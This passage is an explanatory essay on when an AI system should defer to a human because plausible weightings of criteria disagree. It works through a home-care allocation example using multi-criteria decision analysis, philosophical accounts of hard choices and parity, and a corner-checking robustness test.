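# When AI systems should defer because plausible value weightings disagree

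## Weighing several criteria, and two ways to be unsure

Value-disagreement deferral is a rule under which an AI system hands a decision to a human when reasonable ways of weighing the considerations lead to different choices. The rule can apply even when the system has predicted every consequence correctly, unlike the more familiar practice of handing over a case because the system is likely to be wrong. The tools for applying the rule come mostly from multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA), a family of methods for choosing between options on several criteria. Public bodies use MCDA to compare policies, road routes and medical treatments, so most MCDA measurements concern human decision problems rather than the performance of AI systems.

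AI systems do make such trade-offs, though. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, gives the example of a self-driving car whose planner picks a path at every time step by minimising a weighted sum of terms for safety, comfort, progress, lane-centring and energy efficiency. Engineers set the weights by running test scenarios. They want the planner to drive reliably, and on Wang's account none of them would present the weights as a considered ethical view of how to distribute risk on the road.

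### Criteria, scores, weightings and verdicts

Suppose an AI system has one place to fill in a programme that sends carers to older people at home, and three people have applied. The system compares them on three *criteria*, or respects in which one option can be better than another: need, expected benefit and waiting time. It gives each applicant a *score* on each criterion, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, with longer waits scoring higher. Applicant A has by far the greatest need but would benefit only moderately from the care. B needs it less but would benefit more. C scores lower than both on all three criteria.

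Three scores per person do not yet pick a winner. For that the system needs a *weighting*, a list of non-negative numbers, one per criterion, that sum to 1. It multiplies each score by the weight of its criterion and adds up the products:

V = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃

Here s₁, s₂ and s₃ are an applicant's scores on need, expected benefit and waiting time, and w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the weights. The *verdict* under a weighting is the option with the highest weighted sum. *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), by the UK's Government Analysis Function, presents this sum as the standard form of MCDA. *Developing composite indices of geographical access and need for nursing home care*, a study of Ireland, describes it as the most common approach in health care.

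| Applicant | Need | Expected benefit | Waiting time | Total, equal weights | Total, weights (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) | Total, weights (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.600 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.633 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.367 | 0.38 | 0.35 |

With equal weights, B wins narrowly. If the weights favour need, A gets the place by 0.09, and if they favour expected benefit, B gets it by 0.15. The scores on each criterion are the same in all three cases.

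Real programmes face the same problem. Under the Australian Department of Health's *Guidance on priority for home care services* (2024), a person's place in the national queue depended on the time since approval and a priority for service, which was "medium" unless an assessor gave a reason for "high". A new system replaced that queue in November 2025. The department's *Support at Home* (2025) explains that each approved person now falls into one of four priority categories, and funding is allocated by category and date of approval. Any such queue fixes how much waiting makes up for a lower level of need, even if nobody writes that amount down as a weight.

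### What a weight means

A criterion's weight is the amount by which an option's total rises when its score on that criterion moves from worst to best. A weight of 0.5 on need therefore doesn't mean that need is half of what matters. Under the weights (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), moving from worst to best on need adds two and a half times as much to the total as the same move on expected benefit. Under (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), it adds two fifths as much.

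A weight therefore depends on where the scale begins and ends. Suppose 0 on the waiting-time scale means a new applicant and 1 means someone who has waited two years. If the designers change the scale so that 1 means one year, moving from 0 to 1 covers half as much waiting as before, and the weight on waiting time should halve relative to the other two. People miss this when they weigh criteria by their names alone. The UK government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* illustrates the mistake with a family buying a car. If all the cars on the list are about equally safe, safety should get a small weight, however important it sounds, because it does little to distinguish them.

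The remedy is *swing weighting*. An analyst asks which criterion's swing from worst to best matters most, gives that criterion 100 points, has people rate the other swings against it, and rescales the points to sum to 1. The Government Analysis Function rejects weights based on perceived importance as invalid. *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA) Models in Health Technology Assessment of Orphan Drugs*, a review covering drugs for rare diseases, describes a study in which 25 Russian health-care decision-makers weighted ten criteria by both direct rating and swing weighting, and the two methods produced different rankings. The group was small, but the result is a reason for some caution, because part of what looks like disagreement about values may come from how the question was asked.

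A leads B by 0.4 on need, while B leads A by 0.4 on expected benefit and by 0.1 on waiting time. With weights understood this way, A's overall margin over B is 0.4w₁ − 0.4w₂ − 0.1w₃. A therefore wins only if the weight on need exceeds the weight on expected benefit by more than a quarter of the weight on waiting time, and people who disagree about the choice can focus on whether it does.

### Domination, and the limits of the sum

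C scores below both A and B whatever the weights are. A leads C by 0.5 on need and by 0.1 on each of the other criteria, and B leads C by 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2. Each applicant's overall margin over C is a weighted average of those leads, so it cannot fall below 0.1. Decision analysts say that A and B *dominate* C. A system can rule C out without deciding how need compares with benefit, so disagreement about the weights is no reason to consult a human about C.

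However, domination holds only for the criteria on the list. In the Government Analysis Function's worked example about a crisis response centre, two of the six options do worse than some rival on every criterion. The guide still warns against removing them at that stage, because it handles cost separately and either option might be cheap. Dropping C could be a similar mistake if C's care cost a tenth as much as A's and the programme had left cost off its list.

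The weighted sum also works only if the trade-off between any two criteria does not depend on a third. An assessor might think that a long wait should count heavily for people in great need and hardly at all for anyone else. No weighting can represent that view. The guide tells analysts to listen for the words "it depends" and to reconsider the criteria when they hear them. The sum also lets a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another. If people would reject that trade-off past some point, the programme can set a minimum score and exclude options below it before weighing the rest.

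### Doubt about scores and doubt about weights

Suppose the programme has settled on equal weights, but A's expected benefit of 0.4 is a rough estimate and B leads by only 0.033. If the true figure is 0.5, the two applicants tie, and if it is higher, A should get the place. This is doubt about a score. Evidence from a better predictive model, a second assessment, or follow-up data on similar patients can reduce it.

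Suppose instead that every score is exact. The need-heavy weighting still ranks A first, and the benefit-heavy one still ranks B first. The remaining doubt is about the weights. Better prediction cannot settle it, because even a perfect forecast of how A and B would each fare with and without care would not determine how much A's greater need should count against B's greater benefit.

The UK government's guidance includes a worked case with the same structure, in which four options are scored from 0 to 100 on four criteria. With weights of 25, 50, 10 and 15 per cent, option A comes first with 85 points to option C's 78.5. With weights of 20, 60, 10 and 10 per cent, C comes first with 83 points to A's 82.5. (The guidance gives C's score on the first criterion as 40 in one place and 80 in another; both of C's totals follow from 80.) The ranking changes even though the information about the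 options stays the same. Because the numbers are illustrative, they show that a modest change of weights can reverse a verdict, but not how often that happens.

Economists have made a similar distinction. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*, treat recent advances in AI as improvements in prediction, and use "judgment" for the separate process of working out the payoffs. *Pareto climate economics* (2026) uses "value uncertainty" for problems in which no single ordered scale ranks the policies. It distinguishes this from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge.

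Wang makes the point with Sartre's example of a student who must choose between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. The choice would probably still be hard even if he could foresee exactly what he would contribute to the war and how his mother would fare. A minority of philosophers hold that such a choice is hard because the chooser is ignorant of something. But on their view the student presumably lacks knowledge about value, which a better forecast of the two futures would not give him.

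Better prediction can still make a dispute over weights irrelevant to a particular case. If a second assessment raised A's expected benefit from 0.4 to 0.8, A would win by 0.17 under the need-heavy weighting and by 0.05 under the benefit-heavy one. The people who favour those weightings would disagree as much as before, but their disagreement would no longer affect who gets this place. When the scores are easy to check, it seems sensible to check them before involving anyone in an argument about values.

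MCDA can separate uncertainty about how well options perform from uncertainty about how much each criterion matters. *Estimating the value of medical treatments to patients* lists criterion weights and performance scores as separate inputs, with experts assessing how well each treatment performs. The Government Analysis Function also advises getting the two inputs from different people. Subject matter experts advise on performance and should not express preferences while doing so, while "decision stakeholders" supply the preferences and should not be relied on for the facts. *Using multi-criteria decision analysis to describe stakeholder preferences*, which compared ways of improving prescribing in England, ran a simulation of 1,000 random draws under three scenarios: uncertain scores, uncertain weights, and both together. An analyst who runs only the combined scenario cannot tell whether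 an unstable ranking calls for more data or for a discussion of priorities.

In practice, the line between scores and weights is less clear than the arithmetic suggests, because scores also contain value judgments. In the crisis-centre example, somebody had to decide that raising a system's capacity from 80 to 100 calls an hour adds 50 points to its score, while raising it from 180 to 200 adds about 10. In the home-care case, "expected benefit" might mean extra months of living at home, fewer falls, or relief for the family, and each would produce different scores. *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (2023) examines this problem in systems that predict a score to allocate scarce resources. If models that predict different targets are about equally helpful for the task, the choice of target remains open, much as the choice of weights does. A test that varies only the weights will miss disagreement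 about how to score.

### What a deferral rule has to specify

*Error-based deferral* means handing a decision to a human because the system's prediction is likely to be wrong, or a human's is likely to be better. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes one such method, learning to defer, which also includes a penalty for asking. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) notes that this method can help because the human has information the model lacks. *Value-disagreement deferral* means handing a decision to a human because reasonable weightings for that decision, called the *plausible set*, lead to different verdicts. If the plausible set includes both the need-heavy and the benefit-heavy weighting, a human decides who gets the home-care place, however good the scores are. If it includes only the equal and benefit-heavy weightings, B wins under both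 and the system can act.

Either kind of rule needs a threshold and a trigger for the system to check, which is an estimated chance of error in one case and a difference between verdicts in the other. The strictest threshold for value disagreement makes the system defer if even one weighting gives a different verdict. A looser one would let it act when nearly all the weightings agree or when little is at stake. The rule must also specify what happens after the handover, including who decides, whether that person's decision stands, and what the system does in the meantime. The last question is decisive for some systems. Wang observes that an automated car that passed every hard choice to its driver would defeat its own purpose and create serious safety hazards.

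Australia's home-care system shows what goes wrong when the person who receives an algorithm's result has no power to decide. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* describes a rules-based algorithm that sorts older people into funding levels and a separate one that sets their priority category. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates federal agencies, reported in October 2026 that the law gives assessors no authority to replace the results, even when they judge an outcome clinically inappropriate. The Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithms' clinical results were correct, but recommended a law that would let officials substitute their own decision when an outcome is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The government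 expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. Even the Ombudsman's broader proposal would probably not cover a case like that of A and B, where giving the place to either could be clinically appropriate and the open question is which of two good claims should come first.

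## Why disagreement between weightings may be a reason to hand over

Applicant A gets the home-care place under the need-heavy weighting, and B gets it under the benefit-heavy one. What the system should do then depends partly on why nobody can give it the right weighting.

There may be a right weighting that nobody knows. In that case, either A or B has the stronger claim, and someone who understood enough about the value of relieving need and of producing benefit could say which. Alternatively, people may reasonably disagree. A nurse who has looked after neglected patients may put need first, a planner with a fixed budget may put benefit first, and neither can show that the other is mistaken.

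A single well-informed person might also be entitled to use either weighting. To separate this possibility from ignorance and disagreement, Wang imagines that all ethics experts agree, with full certainty, on which values matter and how to combine them, and also agree that no single set of precise weights is correct. The choice between A and B could still be hard for them. Philosophers call such options *incommensurable*, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Tech Policy Press's *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices* raises this possibility for almost the same case, expressing doubt that there is an objective answer to whether scarce health resources should go to the worst off or to those who would benefit most.

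### The small-improvement test

People can also fail to rank two options because the options are equally good, and then picking either loses nothing. Philosophers use the *small-improvement test* to rule this out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates it with Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equal, a slightly improved legal career would have to be better than the musical one. It doesn't seem to be, so the original careers are not equal.

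Suppose B has waited a little longer than recorded, which raises B's waiting score from 0.6 to 0.65. Under the weights (0.425, 0.375, 0.2), A and B were tied at 0.6325, and B is now ahead. Anyone who thought the two claims equal should now give B the place. But someone torn between need and benefit would probably still be torn, because A still leads under the need-heavy weighting, by 0.075 instead of 0.09, and B still leads under the benefit-heavy one.

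The test doesn't show why the choice is hard, though. A person who believed in a correct but unknown ranking would also stay undecided after a small improvement to B, since A's unknown lead might be bigger than the improvement. John Broome argues that the choice is hard because "better" is vague. Like "bald", it has borderline cases, so it may be neither true nor false that A is better than B. Critics have produced counterexamples to a principle that Broome's argument needs, but other philosophers point out that vagueness would explain the same reactions without that principle.

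Ruth Chang, a philosopher of law at Oxford, holds instead that two options can be *on a par*, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Chang compares Mozart with Michelangelo for creativity, then imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the one before, ending with one who is clearly worse than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. If a small difference in one respect cannot make comparable things incomparable, Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. Chang concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are on a par, since neither is better and they are not equal. Several philosophers dispute the premise about small differences.

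Whether a case involves ignorance, disagreement, vagueness or parity, a system that tries several weightings would find that the verdict changes with the weights and that a small improvement to one option does not settle it. The designers therefore have to decide for themselves which of these they are dealing with.

### When either preference is permissible

*Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion* (Hájek and Rabinowicz, 2021) gives the account that fits most closely with testing several weightings. Each admissible weighting produces one permissible ranking of the options. A is better than B if every permissible ranking puts A above B, and the two are equally good if every permissible ranking puts them level. If permissible rankings differ over A and B, the two are incommensurable. So if the plausible weightings are exactly the admissible ones, a robust verdict identifies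 an option that is better than its rivals, and there is nothing for a human to settle.

Hájek and Rabinowicz also let incommensurability come in degrees. If nearly all permissible rankings put A above B, A is "almost better". A system that acts on such comparisons without asking can go wrong, because a series of almost-better steps can lead to a worse option. Suppose three permissible rankings order four options, from best to worst, as 3, 2, 1, 4; 2, 1, 4, 3; and 1, 4, 3, 2. Two of the three favour option 2 over option 1, two favour 3 over 2, and two favour 4 over 3. A system that kept switching to whatever most rankings preferred could therefore move from 1 to 4, even though all three rankings put 1 above 4. In longer sequences, the majority at each step can be as close to unanimity as one likes. A system that acts on near-agreement should at least compare all the options together.

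The model also makes deferral harder to justify. If preferring A and preferring B are both permissible, a system that gives A the place has not compared them wrongly, and a human who took over could not compare them any better. But Hájek and Rabinowicz use "permissible" to describe which preferences are fitting, which they distinguish from legal, social and moral permission. When the place belongs to a public programme, the fact that preferring A is fitting does not determine who may act on that preference.

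### Chang's case for bringing in a human

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang offers a reason why a human should choose even when neither option is better. Chang accepts that machines will increasingly make choices for people instead of advising them, and proposes that designers build machines to recognise hard choices, meaning choices between options on a par, and to bring in a human when they arise. Wang quotes Chang's conclusion that in such cases a machine should "halt its processing and await human input".

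Chang thinks it is always intrinsically permissible to choose by tossing a coin when someone faces uncertainty, incomparability or vagueness, but never when the options are on a par. "Intrinsically" means because of how the options relate to each other, not because of outside considerations such as saving time.

Chang's explanation is that people can commit to an option in a hard choice, which a coin cannot do. Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports a talk in which Chang said that people facing a hard choice either commit or drift. Committing means putting oneself behind some feature of an option, which makes that option more valuable than it was before. A machine might predict the commitment, but the prediction would not create the value. In Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview, Chang compares relying on a machine with letting well-meaning parents choose one's career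 and spouse. None of the choices has to be bad, but the person ends up with the life the parents wanted. Chang worries that a machine forces a ranking where there is none, and that doing so at scale amounts to misalignment.

The comparison works best for choices about one's own life. If someone asks a system whether to go into law or music, the commitment is clearly theirs to make. The official who would take over the home-care decision is choosing for two strangers, and it isn't obvious why that official's commitment to need should give B a reason to accept losing. In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2019) adapt Chang's ideas to systems that affect many people and treat the hard choices as political. They want developers to give the affected groups channels for dissent during design, training and deployment, which is much more than a single reviewer can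 provide.

The proposal also relies on the claim that hard choices should not be settled by a coin toss, which is not secure enough to support it. The claim applies only if hard choices are cases of parity rather than vagueness, and philosophers still dispute this. Wang rejects the claim for minor choices. For example, a tourist choosing between Lisbon, which may be cheaper, and Barcelona, which has Gaudí's architecture, can reasonably just pick one if the two seem incommensurable. Even as Chang words the claim, an outside consideration such as a shortage of time might justify a coin toss.

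Wang adds that people have long let ordinary computer programs choose for them without asking those programs to recognise hard choices. A program that sorts a waiting list by date is an example. Wang says the matter has become more pressing because people often give AI systems more general tasks and supervise them less directly.

Chang is now trying to turn the idea into software. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a one-year project in which a recruitment system would flag hard choices to the hiring committee. The committee would say which values matter most, and its answer would shape the appointment and the algorithm's later behaviour. The project uses simplified models, so it can show how such a system might work but not how often it would help a real committee.

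### What an optimiser cannot identify or resolve

Wang argues that AI agents designed as optimisers cannot recognise hard choices, and calls this the *Identification Problem*. An agent that combines its criteria into one number gives any two options either different totals or the same total, so it cannot represent two options that are neither ranked nor equal.

Some systems avoid a single number by listing every option that no other option dominates, but a system that asked a human whenever this list had more than one option would ask far too often. Suppose a fourth applicant, D, scores 0.1 on need, 0.1 on expected benefit and 0.7 on waiting time. D joins A and B on the list because D has waited longest, so no other applicant dominates D. But D's total is at most 0.3 under the equal, need-heavy and benefit-heavy weightings, far behind the winner each time. The list therefore mixes hard choices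 with easy ones, and it would also include options that are exactly equal.

If a model gives two actions a probability of 50 per cent each, the choice may be hard, but the model may also lack information or the actions may be equally good. Records of human choices are similarly ambiguous. A tourist who went to Lisbon may have preferred it all along, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it after thinking.

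In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) study a game in which a machine tries to serve a person whose preferences it must learn. The machine can act, defer to the person or do nothing. If the person is fully rational, the machine always stays under supervision. If the person sometimes errs, the machine can stay under supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about what the person wants. If a survey forces the person to choose between options they cannot compare, they may answer differently from one month to the next. The machine sees this inconsistency as irrationality, which can weaken its reason to defer. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the machine must be able to represent incomplete preferences.

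Wang thinks the Identification Problem may be solvable, for example with a set of reward models that weigh the objectives differently, but the *Resolution Problem* would remain. Wang uses "resolving" a hard choice to mean coming to prefer one option by deliberating and rethinking one's aims. Tossing a coin or going back to a single weighting selects an option without resolving the choice. Wang argues that no known technology lets an AI agent revise its objectives as people do, because even systems that adjust their own reward models follow learning rules that humans wrote. Giving these systems more freedom would be risky, because they might adopt aims that people do not share.

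Handing over may not resolve the disagreement either. A reviewer with forty files to clear by Friday may pick A just to move on, which resolves it no better than flipping a coin would.

### Objectives that leave some comparisons open

Eckersley (2019) argues in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that high-stakes systems should not have an objective that ranks every pair of outcomes. The argument starts from population ethics, which asks how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people at different levels of wellbeing. Philosophers have shown that several attractive principles in this field conflict, so no complete ranking can satisfy them all. Together the principles form a cycle in which one requires the second outcome to be better than the first, another requires the third to be better than the second, and so on, until the last requires the first outcome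 to be better than the final one.

Eckersley considers two replacements. One is a *partial order*, which allows the system to treat some pairs of outcomes as incommensurable. To escape a cycle, the system must leave at least two of the comparisons open. The other is a probability for each comparison, such as a 70 per cent chance that A is better than B. If a cycle contains *n* requirements, any single ranking violates at least one of them, so the probabilities of violation add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 1/*n* or higher. With four requirements, the system must accept a chance of at least 25 per cent of violating a particular requirement.

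A system with a partial order still has to do something when the order doesn't rank its options. Eckersley lists doing nothing, asking a human, choosing randomly, searching for a clearly better action, treating the options as equal, and doing research to break the tie, and admits that none is ideal. A system that estimates how likely each action is to be best can follow a more definite rule. It takes the most likely action if that action leads the runner-up by a set margin, and otherwise asks a human. If the margin is 30 percentage points and the system gives A a 60 per cent chance of being best and B 40 per cent, it asks, because A leads by only 20 points.

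The theorems apply directly only where principles form such a cycle. The home-care case has no cycle, because each weighting ranks A, B and C consistently. Eckersley expects similar conflicts among other values, such as freedom and fairness, but the theorems do not prove this.

### Averaging over the weightings

A system could also combine the weightings and never ask. The best-known way of doing this, *maximising expected choiceworthiness*, comes from work on how to act when unsure which moral theory is right. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, set out the framework. Each theory gives every action a number, its *choiceworthiness*. Each theory also has a *credence*, a number between 0 and 1, and the credences sum to 1. For two theories with credences c₁ and c₂, the expected choiceworthiness of an action *a* is

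E(a) = c₁t₁(a) + c₂t₂(a)

where t₁(a) and t₂(a) are the numbers that the two theories give it. The system takes the action with the highest result.

Suppose the two theories are the need-heavy and benefit-heavy weightings, with a credence of 0.5 each. A's totals of 0.68 and 0.53 average 0.605, and B's totals of 0.59 and 0.68 average 0.635, so B gets the place. Because the totals are weighted sums, this is the same as using the single weighting (0.35, 0.35, 0.3). A would win only if the need-heavy weighting had a credence above 0.625. An attraction of this method is that it takes into account how much is at stake under each weighting as well as which option comes first. B wins here because its lead under the benefit-heavy weighting (0.15) is larger than A's lead under the need-heavy one (0.09).

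But this assumes that a difference of 0.1 means the same under both weightings. The designers arranged that by making all weights sum to 1, which is only a convention. Someone who sees need as close to an absolute duty might say that the need-heavy totals understate the seriousness of passing over A by a factor of ten. Multiplying those totals by ten leaves the need-heavy ranking unchanged, but A now wins whenever the need-heavy weighting has a credence above about 0.14.

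Nothing in the rankings shows which scale is right. Szabo and Modgil note that a moral theory with an absolute rule against torture might rate torture as an order of magnitude worse than a theory that looks only at consequences would. A theory with very few supporters can then decide the outcome, a result they call fanatical. Eckersley makes a related objection to fixed exchange rates. A rate between total and average wellbeing that seems sensible for today's population could make the average irrelevant if the population became much larger.

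The credences need an interpretation too. If a correct weighting exists but is unknown, a credence is the probability that a given weighting is the correct one, and averaging makes sense. Szabo and Modgil instead use credences as a proxy for the share of people who support each theory, which makes the method a kind of vote. If several weightings are permissible and none is uniquely correct, a credence can't be the probability that a weighting is the correct one.

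Letting the credences vary with the situation causes a further problem, because the system may then choose an action that every theory ranks lower. In Szabo and Modgil's example, a small firefighting robot must choose between saving a patient and saving scarce insulin, and has too little time to predict the consequences of saving the insulin. It seems right to give less credence to a consequence-based evaluation of that action. But suppose one theory scores actions *a* and *b* at 2 and 1, and another scores them at 10 and 9. Both prefer *a*. If the first theory gets 90 per cent of the credence when evaluating *a*, and the second gets 90 per cent when evaluating *b*, then *a* scores 2.8 and *b* scores 8.2, so *b* wins. Szabo and Modgil don't think this is necessarily a defect, but it would be a strange result for a system that is supposed to act freely when all weightings agree.

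### Tossing a coin, or settling the weights in advance

Randomising is fast and takes little effort, and Wang allows that it may be fairer. It also partly addresses Chang's worry about scale. A system with one fixed weighting would resolve every close case in the same direction, while a coin would not systematically favour need or benefit. Eckersley defends random choice among well-supported actions on similar grounds.

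The case for flipping a coin is strongest when either preference is permissible, because then neither outcome is a mistake. If a correct weighting exists and the system has 90 per cent credence in one candidate, a fair coin ignores that confidence. If people disagree, a fair coin gives a view held by one person in twenty the same chance as the majority's. Even when both options are permissible, randomising can seem the wrong way to make a grave choice, such as whether Sartre's student should go to war or stay with his mother.

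The remaining alternative is to choose the weights once, as policy. Wang describes a study by Bertsimas and colleagues of how far a donated liver should travel. Sharing organs more widely helps the sickest patients wherever they live, but lengthens transport and adds risk. The researchers used historical US data to simulate hundreds of policies, including one that ranked patients by medical urgency minus a fixed penalty for distance. For each policy they recorded total deaths, differences in access between regions, transport distance, and the spread of transplants across levels of severity. They eliminated any policy that was worse than another on at least one measure and better on none, and left the choice among the rest to policymakers. Once a policy is in force, the algorithm ranks the candidates for each organ without referring the choice to a person.

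Fixed weights suit reasonable disagreement well because people can argue about the trade-off in public before they know which patients it will favour, and because similar cases are then treated alike. If a different official settled each close home-care case, two applicants with A's scores could get opposite answers in the same week. Fixed weights are also defensible when several weightings are permissible, provided that the policymakers choose one of them.

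However, a fixed setting can hide a disputed value judgment. Dobbe and colleagues discuss a test in which the American Civil Liberties Union used Amazon's face-recognition system to compare members of Congress with arrest photographs. The organisation reported that 40 per cent of the members falsely matched were people of colour. Amazon replied that the testers had used a lower confidence threshold than it recommended for such a task. The technical argument hid a disagreement about whether the company and its customers, or the public exposed to the errors, should set the standard of safety.

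### Who is entitled to decide

Disagreement between weightings does not by itself show that a human should make the choice. If a correct weighting exists but is unknown, the argument also needs the premise that the human is more likely to find it. The rule would then be close to error-based deferral, except that the possible error is about values. The premise is plausible when a system works for one person and the weights are that person's own, but much less plausible when an official is choosing between strangers. Eckersley warns that humans often miss important ethical principles, and that their answers to a series of paired choices show the same conflicting requirements. If the human is no more likely to find the correct weighting, averaging is the more natural response, despite its problems with scales.

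When a system hands over a decision because people reasonably disagree, the reviewer needs authority more than knowledge. MINT's *Paper in AI & Society (2025)* summarises Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov's argument that neither crowdsourcing, nor training on human feedback, nor training on written principles gives a system's controversial outputs enough justification or political legitimacy where people reasonably disagree about morality. But an official who happens to be on duty doesn't obviously have more legitimacy than a published set of weights. Consulting more people doesn't avoid the problem either, because, as Baum and Slavkovik (2025) point out in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, deciding who has a say, how to measure their views and how to combine them is itself a moral choice. Reasonable disagreement is therefore a reason to have the weights set by a body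 with the standing to set them, and to hand over individual cases only to people whom that body has authorised to decide.

If either preference is permissible, the system has reason to hand over the choice only if it matters who chooses. The human doesn't need to know better or break a tie between rival groups. Chang's idea of commitment explains why it matters for choices about a person's own life, where the system should ask that person. For small matters, a coin toss is enough. For the home-care place, it most likely matters because the losing applicant should be able to get an explanation from someone accountable for the decision. Wang suggests that people may want to reserve some trade-offs for humans even if AI agents could make them, and notes that randomising partly releases whoever uses it from accountability.

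Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, questions whether somebody must always carry that responsibility. A *responsibility gap* arises when a machine acts and nobody is properly answerable for what it did. Danaher argues that some of these gaps are welcome, though most writers want to close them. If so, making an official choose between A and B could impose a burden that a fixed rule or a lottery would avoid, and the applicants could still hold the programme to account for adopting that rule or lottery.

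## Testing whether a verdict survives every plausible weighting

The strictest rule for deciding which value disagreements a system should hand over is unanimity. The system acts on an option if it comes first under every weighting in the plausible set W, and otherwise defers. It can still act when options tie for first under every weighting. For example, if the top two applicants have identical scores, the system can pick either.

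Economists apply the same test to *composite indices*, the weighted sums that rank countries or universities. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012), in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, define a *robustness relation* between two options x and y:

x R_W y if and only if V(x; w) ≥ V(y; w) for every w in W

Here V(x; w) is x's total under the weighting w. B has this relation to C. If W contains both the need-heavy and the benefit-heavy weighting, neither A nor B has it to the other, so that pair is unranked. The relation is transitive: if x ranks at least as high as y under every weighting in W, and y ranks at least as high as z, then x ranks at least as high as z. A system that switches only when the new option ranks at least as high under every weighting in W therefore can't end up with an option that ranks below its original one under all of them. The majority-following system in Hájek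 and Rabinowicz's example did end up with such an option.

Foster and colleagues also prove a converse. A way of ranking options must be the robustness relation for some set of weightings if it is transitive, respects domination, keeps its order when both options are mixed with the same third one, and has no sudden jumps. A designer who accepts those conditions only has to choose the set of weightings, W.

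Sen (1970) developed a related idea in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, looking for middle ground between assuming that different people's welfare is fully comparable and assuming it is not comparable at all. As Foster and colleagues explain, Sen allows a range of rates for converting one person's welfare into another's, and ranks one state of society above another only if its total welfare is larger at every rate in the range. If the rates are rescaled to sum to 1, they become weightings, and Sen's ranking becomes the robustness relation.

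*Knightian decision theory. Part I* (Bewley 2002) uses probabilities where Sen uses conversion rates. Someone who cannot pin down the odds prefers one gamble to another only if its expected value is higher under every probability distribution in a set. When the distributions disagree, the person sticks with existing plans, which Bewley calls *inertia*. Deferral plays the same role for an AI system when value weightings disagree. Bewley concedes that rationality permits inertia but does not require it, and the same is true of deferral. The test can show that the weightings disagree, but asking a human needs a separate justification. In the home-care programme, waiting also does harm, because neither A nor B gets any care until an official handles the file.

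### Why the corners are enough

W usually contains infinitely many weightings. Suppose it contains every weighting in which each of the three weights lies between 0.2 and 0.5. Because the weights must sum to 1, this set forms a hexagon whose six corners are the orderings of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). At each corner, one weight is at its maximum of 0.5, another is at its minimum of 0.2, and the third is the remaining 0.3. Seth and McGillivray (2018) prove in *Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness* that when all criteria share the same bounds, the corners are the rearrangements of the most unequal weighting the bounds allow.

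The system needs to check only these corners. Every weighting in the hexagon is a mixture of them, and B's margin over A is a weighted sum, so B's margin at any point is the same mixture of its margins at the corners. If B leads at all six, it leads everywhere, because an average of positive numbers cannot be negative. The procedure is short:

1. List the corners of W.
2. Work out every option's total at each corner.
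3. If one option is first or joint first at every corner, act on it.
4. Otherwise, defer.

| Weights on need, benefit, waiting | A | B | C | Leader and margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.37 | A by 0.06 |
| (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.38 | A by 0.09 |
| (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.35 | B by 0.10 |
| (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.35 | B by 0.15 |
| (0.3, 0.2, 0.5) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.38 | B by 0.01 |
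| (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.37 | B by 0.09 |

A leads at two corners and B at four, so the system defers. It doesn't choose B by majority, because a lead for A at even one corner would be enough to make it defer.

The shortcut requires W to be a *convex polytope*, a shape with flat sides and no dents. Upper and lower bounds produce one, and so do statements such as "need counts at least as much as waiting time". Salo and Hämäläinen (2004) point out in *Preference Programming*, a review of methods for incomplete preferences, that looser statements, such as "cost is among the three most important attributes", may produce a set with dents. This is a minor problem here, because the system can cut such a set into convex pieces and check the corners of each.

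The number of corners grows with the number of criteria but often stays manageable. Seth and McGillivray's formula gives 252 corners for ten criteria with each weight between 0.05 and 0.15.

Overlapping ranges of totals are easy to mistake for disagreement between weightings. B's total runs from 0.59 to 0.68 across W. An applicant who scored 0.03 below B on every criterion would have totals from 0.56 to 0.65. The ranges overlap, yet B is ahead by 0.03 under every weighting. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, calls the comparison of whole ranges *interval dominance* and notes that it keeps more options, arguably too many. A system that used it would defer in cases where the weightings agree.

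### Which options to pass on

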